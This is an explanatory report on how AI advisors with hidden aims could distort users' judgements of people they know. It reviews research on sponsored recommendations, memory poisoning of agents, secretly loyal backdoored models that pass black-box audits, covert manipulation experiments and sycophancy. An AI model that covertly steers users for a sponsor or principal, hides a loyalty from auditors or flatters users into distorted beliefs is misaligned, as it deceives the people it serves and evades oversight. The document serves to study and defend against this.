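*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to a mild commercial hint in those instructions. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one, on a similar schedule, for $500 to $700. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

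*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored airline. The open-weight models still brought up a sponsored alternative in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those cases they didn't make the sponsorship clear, which would make the influence covert.

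When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time. Maya could likewise ask for a table of what Tom promised and when he delivered it. But Tom's behavior is harder to put in a table than flight prices, and the table might leave out something like an apology.

These tests show that models will follow a company's hint, and a separate experiment with sponsored books tested whether such hints change what people choose. Instructions used outside of tests have also favoured particular people. In February 2025 users found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told its Grok model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the instruction and blamed an employee.

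### Planted memories

Someone outside the company that runs an assistant cannot edit the assistant's instructions, but may be able to get text into its memory. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents 50 different prompts, found over 60 days, from 31 companies trying to do this. The companies were real businesses rather than criminals, in fields that included health, finance and law. They hid the prompts behind helpful-looking features on their websites. Each prompt was an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar.

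Microsoft's count includes attempts that may have failed. The prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. All the prompts promoted a company or its website. They are good evidence that outsiders want to influence what assistants remember, but they don't show that anyone has used the method against a colleague.

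Text can slant an agent's advice without containing an instruction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that checks email, messages and news in the background. The version they tested kept what it read in the same memory as the user's conversations, so a false claim it read while the user was away could later appear as its own advice. The researchers placed misleading posts on a copy of a social network for AI agents, then asked the agents about software security, finance and academic references. The posts misled the agents in up to 61% of cases within the same session. Routine saving carried the false claims into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and they affected up to 76% of answers in later sessions.

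These are the highest rates, not averages. They also come from a version released in January 2026, and a fix proposed in February addressed part of the problem. But the route seems relevant to Maya. If one of Tom's rivals told her that Tom had lost a client, she would know who was making the claim and could discount it. If her advisor stated the same claim as fact weeks later, she would have less reason to doubt it.

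### Secret loyalties

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call whoever a secretly loyal model serves its "principal", which could be a government, a company or an executive at an AI company. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, states that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

Such loyalties can be narrow or broad. At the narrowest, a specific cue triggers one fixed action. At the broadest, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and chooses how best to serve the principal. To create either kind, someone has to interfere with the model's training or weights, so the most likely culprits are insiders at an AI company or a state that has gained access to one. The known deliberate examples are research prototypes.

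Kwon and colleagues consider the threat serious partly because customers and journalists can't object to a loyalty they don't know about, as they could to one in a company's published rules. The prototypes are also worrying. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models, and black-box audits with realistic access failed to tell these models from ordinary ones. In January, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, an essay from the research group Forethought, had said that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models, which now looks too optimistic for the narrow kind. It is still unclear whether anyone could build the broad kind with current methods.

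Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, expects the risk to become serious within a few years, once AI systems can carry out AI research and a loyal model can pass its loyalty on to its successors. But Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful aims that arise by accident, partly because few principals are worth worrying about. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority ones, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training, and testers could check for loyalty to each by name. Different companies' models are also unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check each other's work. And companies can monitor what their staff ask AI systems to do, and keep any culprit they catch away from the next model.

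Banerjee's remaining reason is that defenders could try the attack themselves and learn what traces it leaves, but the essay describes this reason as weaker. The cross-checking argument would fail if one company pulled far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

The two sides also disagree about how hard a loyalty is to install. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker must get the model to learn exactly the intended aim, which could be difficult if training is as unpredictable as many researchers fear. Banerjee replies, in effect, that the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because two sets of experiments produced loyalties that worked as intended without affecting the model's other behaviour.

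Most of this debate is about coups and other seizures of power, and some of it carries over poorly to personal advice. A model would need great capabilities to help someone take over a country, but almost any model can leave an apology out of a summary. The short list of principals is also less useful to testers, who could check whether a model favours a particular president but wouldn't think to check for a bias against Tom. But hardly anyone able to tamper with a widely used model would care about Tom. A secret loyalty would be a more realistic worry if Maya's sister were a journalist investigating the company that made Maya's advisor.

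### Aims that nobody intended

In July 2025, people found that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts. The company attributed it to the model's information about its own origins. This is the clearest case of a deployed assistant giving one individual's opinions special weight without telling its users in advance. It does not establish that anyone trained Grok to do this, or that the model had a general aim of serving Musk.

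*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several ways a loyalty could develop by accident. Serving the chief executive's interests might happen to earn high rewards during training, and the essay cites Grok as a possible example. A model that knows who made it could also pick up loyalty to its creator from human stories, where such loyalty is common.

Training can also have side effects that seem unrelated to its purpose. In experiments that Banerjee describes, researchers trained models on examples of insecure code that contained nothing explicit about values. The models went on to endorse violence and assert that AIs should enslave humans. Training an assistant to drive a hard bargain might conceivably make it more suspicious of its user's colleagues, though those experiments did not test anything like this.

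### Which sources leave traces

Deliberate slants are likelier than accidental ones to leave a record, but what remains, and who can get at it, depends on the source.

| Source | What it may leave behind | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Leanings from training | A pattern across many answers | Anyone who can run enough tests |
| Rewards for approval or longer use | Reward settings and ratings data | The provider |
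| Advertising | Contracts and payment records | The provider and the advertiser |
| Company instructions | The instructions and their edit history | The company, and sometimes users |
| Planted memories | A stored note, or the message that carried it | The user or an employer's security team |
| Secret loyalty | Altered training data, access logs or changed weights | The provider or an investigator with access |
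| Unintended aims | Odd behaviour, but no record of a decision | Testers and attentive users |

Planted memories are the easiest for Maya to look for. Most assistants let users view their stored memories and delete suspicious ones, according to Microsoft, and a company's security team can search email records for links containing prompts that plant memories. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a claim can lose its source when an assistant saves it, so Maya might find a note that Tom had lost a client and assume she had mentioned it herself.

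The most useful evidence of a secret loyalty is probably inside the company. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes an earlier exercise in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. Searching the data won't always work, though. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which harmless-looking data passed on a trait. Even if investigators found a loyalty, they might not be able to prove that someone planted it deliberately. If models often acquire loyalties by accident, an insider who planted one could claim it was accidental too. That excuse would be less convincing if the model seemed to have learned to hide its loyalty from testers.

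## Have advisors with hidden aims changed people's decisions in experiments?

Three randomised experiments published in 2026 gave people an AI advisor with a hidden aim. In one, the advisor promoted bad purchases and bad ways of coping with personal problems. In another, it favoured one of two reasonable statistical methods, and in the third it promoted sponsored books. All three found large effects on people's choices. None measured what participants thought of someone they knew, so applying the results to Maya and Tom takes some guesswork.

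### Worse purchases and worse ways to cope

In the 2025 preprint *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people an advisor built on GPT-4o. The paper's final version appeared in the journal *PNAS* on 14 September 2026.

Each participant worked through three invented scenarios, which were either all financial or all emotional. The financial ones were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

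In the financial scenarios, the three worse options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the user's budget and needs, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. In the emotional scenarios, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, for instance by taking specific steps and seeking support. The worse options were to avoid the problem, to vent without reflection, and to blame oneself.

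Participants rated all four options, talked to the advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three advisors. The neutral advisor had instructions to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden aim, written into its instructions as a score: 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and nothing for the best one. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three could see the user's results from a short personality test.

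The two advisors with hidden aims raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8 times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which reports the figures from the *PNAS* version. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

The odds are easy to misread. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reported that participants chose unfavourable options five to eight times more often, but odds are not the same as frequency. If *p* is the share of people who prefer a bad option, then

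odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If the share of people who prefer the bad option rose from 10% to 40%, the odds would rise sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.67, but only four times as many people would prefer it. The change in percentage points gives a better sense of the size of the effect.

These figures compare the slanted advisors with the neutral one, which matters because people who used the neutral advisor also switched to harmful options. In the preprint, they did so in 12.8% of emotional cases and more than a quarter of financial ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the underlying model may have contributed. The hidden aim also made participants less likely to switch to the best option. In emotional cases, they did so 28.2% of the time with the neutral advisor, compared with 11.7% and 13.0% with the two slanted advisors.

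Most people still thought the slanted advisors had helped them. *PNAS* gives these shares:

| Advisor | Called it helpful, financial | Called it helpful, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

In the emotional scenarios, the advisor with only a hidden aim was almost as popular as the neutral one. A company relying on satisfaction ratings would have had little reason to suspect it.

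The manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made people more suspicious. In the preprint's financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants whose advisor had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose advisor had only the hidden aim and none of those with the neutral advisor. Each group had about 39 people, so the first two figures represent roughly eleven people and five. Suspicion was rarer in the emotional scenarios, at 9.7%, 8.1% and 2.5% in the same order, and those differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so more people may have had doubts they didn't mention.

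The advisor with the tactics mostly used pleasant ones. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of its responses used what Sabour and colleagues call pleasure induction, while 5.1% used guilt and 1.9% used fabricated information. If an advisor like this were steering Maya away from a difficult conversation with Tom, it would be more likely to make avoidance sound appealing than to invent something he had done.

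The fight with a close friend comes closest to a social judgement, but participants chose how to respond to the fight and did not rate the friend. The self-blame option does contain a judgement that the user is the root of the problem, so an advisor that promoted it would shift blame away from the friend. However, the 20-percentage-point figure combines all the emotional scenarios. The friend was also imaginary, so participants had no memories of the friendship to weigh against the advice.

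### Analysts and their coding agents

Sabour and colleagues' participants had to rely on short descriptions of made-up products and problems. Anthropic's experiment was a harder test because it used professionals who had the evidence in front of them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what). The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand the programme.

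Before making that recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices about method. One was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Another was whether to calculate the result for every farm in the cooperative or only for those in the programme. The other two were how to compare the farms and how to weight the data. Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. Another coin flip decided its position on the final recommendation.

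The analysts did not know about the coin flips. The agent had to argue honestly for its side without distorting the data, and to abandon its position if the evidence contradicted it. It was therefore much more constrained than Sabour and colleagues' advisors, which were free to mislead people.

The coin flips also remove the need to decide what a neutral advisor would recommend. If the agent had no influence, analysts would agree with it about half the time, whichever method was better, but they agreed 86% of the time. Agreement was lowest on which farms to include (81%) and highest on how to measure productivity (92%), according to OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*.

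Herdagdelen and colleagues' main estimate expresses the same result as a difference. When the agent favoured the first option, about 86% of analysts chose it, and when the agent favoured the second, only about 14% chose the first:

86 − 14 = 72 percentage points.

This is the gap between two agents pushing in opposite directions. If the two pushes were equally strong, the effect of each compared with an agent that had no preference would be about half as large, or 36 points.

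The agent also swayed analysts who had stated a preference before hearing its case. They changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The main estimate of the difference was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that a simpler analysis gave a p-value of 0.037, but that both values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and so are easier to pass. With 50 analysts, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

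According to OBOZ.UA, the researchers' explanation for the difference is that analysts had less left to argue about by the time they reached the recommendation. They already had a calculated result and a target productivity gain of 3–4% to compare it with.

But the calculated result depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted the final recommendation using only the agent's positions on those choices. Among analysts who recommended either expanding the programme or ending it, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mostly by influencing the method, although this exploratory result needs repeating.

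The analysts' explanations revealed little of the agent's influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting what they had chosen does not explain this. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as the others. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as those who did not.

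Whether the analysts did anything wrong is debatable. TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. The agent gave honest reasons that an expert could check, which is close to rational persuasion. But its influence was covert, because the analysts did not know that a coin flip had determined which reasons they heard.

Using the agent may also have had benefits. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors in method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But they had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain these differences.

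### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each picked a Kindle book to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books towards the top of the results. The rest used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. A second had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. The fourth had instructions to persuade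 people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the proportion of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
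|---|---|---|
| Search engine, placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, undisguised persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement had little effect. The share of search engine users who chose a sponsored book was not reliably above the 20% expected by chance, and the share was not significantly higher with the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first. The chatbot's persuasive text about the books had a much larger effect. Compared with placement alone, it raised the share by 34.4 percentage points when the persuasion was undisguised and by 13.8 when it was subtle.

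Hiding the persuasion therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by more than half. This suggests a trade-off in covert influence, since persuasion that is harder to notice also works less well. Both unlabelled versions count as covert, because participants did not know which books the chatbot was supposed to favour, although the persuasion was easier to notice in the undisguised version.

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels than without them, but this difference could be due to chance. Only 22.3% of participants under undisguised persuasion and 14.6% under subtle persuasion reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured, as 80.1% of the books named in the first group and 68.0% in the second were sponsored.

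Salvi and colleagues then offered every participant a dollar in place of their book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest, because the people it had persuaded were no more likely than others to give up their books. But most participants in every group preferred the dollar, so many of them probably didn't care much which book they had picked, which could also explain the result.

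The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and barely changed in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. Most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again, perhaps because they had come to want it.

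### What carries over to judgements of people

These experiments are strong evidence that a hidden aim can change what people choose, because the researchers assigned the advisors at random and the effect appeared in three very different tasks with several companies' models. They are weaker evidence about how large the effect would be for a personal AI advisor, because the advisors pushed hard. According to OBOZ.UA, the researchers behind the Anthropic study acknowledge that they deliberately gave the agent strong preferences and that the influence may be weaker in everyday work. The subtle chatbot is probably the closest match for an advisor that has to keep its user's trust for months, and it had the smallest effect of the three persuasive chatbots.

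Many of the participants also had little reason to prefer one option to another. The books were cheap, both statistical methods were defensible, and the fitness trackers had no brand names. Maya, by contrast, already has a definite opinion of Tom. Some analysts did abandon a preference they had stated, so having an opinion does not fully protect a person, but a preference about how to weight farm data is probably easier to give up than an opinion of a colleague.

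The emotional scenarios offer some support for this. The shift was about half as large in these scenarios as in the financial ones. In the preprint, participants kept an initial preference for the best option in 29.9% of emotional cases, compared with 12.6% of financial ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people rely more on their own intuition in emotional matters. If so, Maya might resist her advisor's view of Tom more than its view of a fitness tracker. However, the two sets of scenarios differed in many other ways, and some of the financial options were designed to look like bargains.

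Another important difference is whether people have other evidence to check the advice against. Sabour and colleagues' participants couldn't look up reviews of the products, because the products were invented. Maya can check what her advisor tells her, so she is more like the analysts, who could have run the calculation both ways and compared the results. The analysts still sided with the agent most of the time. Having the evidence may not help much if people rely on the same advisor to work through it, particularly when they use an advisor to save time.

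The analysts' final recommendations suggest how a slant might work in Maya's case. Her advisor may have little success telling her outright that Tom is unreliable, because she knows him and can disagree. It might do better with smaller questions that have two reasonable answers, such as whether a delay was Tom's fault or finance's, or whether a short reply was rude or just hurried. If it leaned against Tom on enough of these, Maya could decide for herself that he is unreliable when her manager asked about the next project. She might then explain her decision in the advisor's words without mentioning the advisor, as most of the analysts did. This is a hypothesis that no experiment has tested with a real colleague.

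People whose assistants share a slant could also reach the same opinion and seem to have done so independently. OBOZ.UA reports this concern about research teams that use models with the same preferences. Similarly, if Maya's manager asked three people about Tom and all three had used the same assistant to read his messages, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

All three experiments were also short. The analysts typically finished in about an hour, and the other participants had only brief conversations with their advisors. Over several months, an advisor would have more chances to influence Maya and would know much more about her than a personality test shows. In the emotional scenarios, participants seemed somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option later on than at the start, but this trend was not statistically significant. But more time would also give Maya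 more chances to notice that the advice did not match what Tom did. An eight-week field experiment on political views found only a small effect.

A direct test would have to slant people's advisors for or against someone they knew, then measure what they thought of that person. This would be hard to do ethically. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical scenarios, excluded people with reported health conditions, and explained the best options at the end. An explanation might not repair a real friendship, especially if the participant had already acted on the advice. Researchers could reduce the risk by using new acquaintances, or by slanting the advice only in the other person's favour, but neither version would show how easily an advisor could turn someone against a friend.

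## Does AI advice already affect how people see partners, relatives and friends?

None of the advisors with hidden aims gave advice about anyone the participants knew. Other researchers have studied people who asked AI about their own partners, relatives and friends, often because of a quarrel. The bias in these studies is mostly sycophancy, which the experimenters deliberately increased or reduced but which companies generally do not intend. People who discussed a real quarrel with an AI that took their side ended up more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to make peace, than people whose AI criticised them. It is less clear whether they thought worse of the other person, and a direct test found no sign that they did.

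### How often AI takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often AI models approve of what their users have done. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The test material included 3,027 requests for personal advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters, all of whom the forum had judged to be at fault.

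The 51% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict for or against the poster, so random verdicts would have cleared about half of the posters. The sample also contained only people whom the forum had blamed, so it cannot show whether the models also blamed people whom the forum had cleared. The requests for ordinary advice are a better test because Reddit users and professional columnists had answered them too. Among answers that took a clear position, these people endorsed what the advice seeker had done in 39%, and the models did so far more often.

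### Feeling in the right about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants, had already appeared in the preprint. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum, such as a dispute about household chores. The forum had judged the poster wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a supportive reply from GPT-4o or a rewritten reply that agreed with the forum.

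Participants then rated how right their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings into one score.

The third experiment used real conflicts. To take part, people had to remember one very similar to one of four examples, which included leaving somebody out and getting involved in someone else's business. More than half of the 1,713 people who signed up had no such conflict. The 800 in the final sample each discussed theirs with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The AI had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how ratings differed between people who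 talked to the supportive AI and those who talked to the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quarrel, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Invented quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

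The effects were smallest for real quarrels, which fits the idea that people are harder to sway when they have their own memories of what happened. But the live experiment differed in other ways too, and nobody had established that its participants were in the wrong.

In the experiments with invented quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of those who received a critical reply from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received a supportive one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the messages. For the real quarrels, the researchers measured only what people intended to do, so they do not know whether anyone made up afterwards.

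These effects were about the same whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much when they thought it came from AI. Many described the supportive AI as "objective" or "fair", about as often as people who had the critical AI did, according to the preprint. If Maya told her advisor about snapping at Tom in a meeting, she too might mistake its support for an outsider's impartial opinion.

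The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The one-point gap in the live experiment therefore combines the effect of support with the effect of criticism. If the two were equally strong, support alone would account for about half a point. It could also account for much less, because people might react more strongly to being told they behaved unacceptably than to being told they did nothing wrong. Only the supportive version is a fair stand-in for a real product, since it approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

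The experiments also measured what people thought of themselves. Somebody who feels more in the right will probably blame the other person more, but participants did not rate the other person's character or motives. The supportive AI's replies mentioned the other person and considered their point of view less often than the critical AI's did. This suggests that an advisor could indirectly make Maya less forgiving by discussing her frustration at length and hardly mentioning why Tom might have been short with her.

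### Three weeks of personal advice

Eight rounds of chat is also a short test. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who was not involved in the study and sees its results as "a bit of a floor" for how sycophantic these models can be. Calacci has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

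Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied longer use and included a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (May 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 participants. To create the neutral AI, they had GPT-4o write a reply without instructions to take a side, then used a second step to remove any remaining praise or approval.

In the longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a supportive AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had four conversations a week for three weeks. They chose each topic from a list of 16, which focused on doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. After three weeks, the supportive and neutral groups differed in several ways:

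- **Satisfaction.** People with the supportive AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD.
- **Where they would go for advice.** They still leaned slightly towards close friends and family over the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale.
- **Feeling understood.** They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

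These effects are small. People with the supportive AI did not spend measurably less time with others, and they felt no less understood by them. The researchers had also planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating. Ordinary use might have less effect, because the study used topics on which a supportive AI and a neutral one were especially likely to differ. But the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, and an advisor with months of memories might make its user feel better understood.

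One possible explanation for the lower satisfaction is that people who had complained about a friend or partner to a supportive AI came to think worse of that person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the supportive AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral AI, and they were no worse at considering the other person's perspective.

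The researchers think it more likely that an AI that offers understanding without effort makes human company seem worse by comparison. In their analysis, the narrower gap in feeling understood accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But they could not randomly assign how understood people felt, so this analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

The study of blame seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, but the two teams made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive AI with one that condemned the user, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with one that stayed impartial. They also asked different questions, since a person can feel more justified without thinking worse of the other side. Another result from the three-week study suggests that the comparison matters. People with the supportive AI felt more certain of their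 own views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from the criticism. (The evidence on certainty is mixed, though. In a separate study with one conversation, people said the supportive AI had given them more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral AI had.)

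Measuring blame after one conversation also doesn't rule out a gradual change over months, and the three-week study did not report on blame. People with the supportive AI showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above particular people in their lives, but this could easily be chance.

In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues found clearer evidence of a change in how people saw someone outside the problem. The 592 participants described a personal situation and named the friend, relative or partner they would normally talk to about it. Those who then discussed it with a supportive AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand than those who used a neutral AI (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough (0.26 SD).

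For Maya, that could mean losing a second opinion. After a comforting chat about Tom, she might decide not to call her sister, who might have pointed out that Tom had a new baby and was probably exhausted. The advisor would have slightly changed what Maya expected of her sister without giving an opinion about her.

Many people would choose the supportive AI anyway. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the supportive one as the style they most wanted to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

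### Verdicts on people in real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide what the AI does, so the results cannot show how often real assistants pass judgement on the people in users' lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such judgements in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

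They wanted to know when an assistant might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or with actions that went against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next. The researchers therefore counted conversations with the *potential* for each kind of distortion, and rated the potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In shortened form, their two highest levels were:

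| What the AI could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI supports doubtful beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes information up |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks for moral judgements, and the AI decides what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

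If Maya's advisor agreed, without evidence, that Tom was trying to get her removed from the project, that would count under beliefs. If she kept asking whether Tom was a bad person and accepted the answers, that would count under value judgements. If she sent him an angry message that the advisor had written in full, that could count under actions.

A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated and described the rest. The researchers grouped these descriptions to study common patterns without reading private chats. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often between, say, mild and moderate.

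Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier than average. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

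Other people featured heavily in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderate or severe. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling where beliefs were at risk, and the behaviour or character of someone in the user's life where value judgements were at risk. In some severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users to leave them, or divided the blame for a dispute into percentages. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disagreed with them. Claude mostly agreed with what users already believed and seldom invented facts.

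These findings don't show that the verdicts were wrong. Some partners are abusive, and a user might benefit from being told so. The rating for value judgements depends on whether the AI acted as the judge, so both sound and unfair verdicts could count. The figures also lack a neutral baseline, so they are best read as a count of opportunities for influence, many of which may have had no effect.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting someone. In 0.018%, a user had taken an action that did not seem to reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases for value judgements.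 All these figures are probably too low, because they depend on users returning to the same conversation to describe what happened, and people whose opinion of a friend has changed without their noticing would not report it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when the user seemed to have acted on a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that someone had made a distorted value judgement or taken an action they regretted. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn of the angry message Maya regretted sending but miss an unfair opinion of Tom that she still held.

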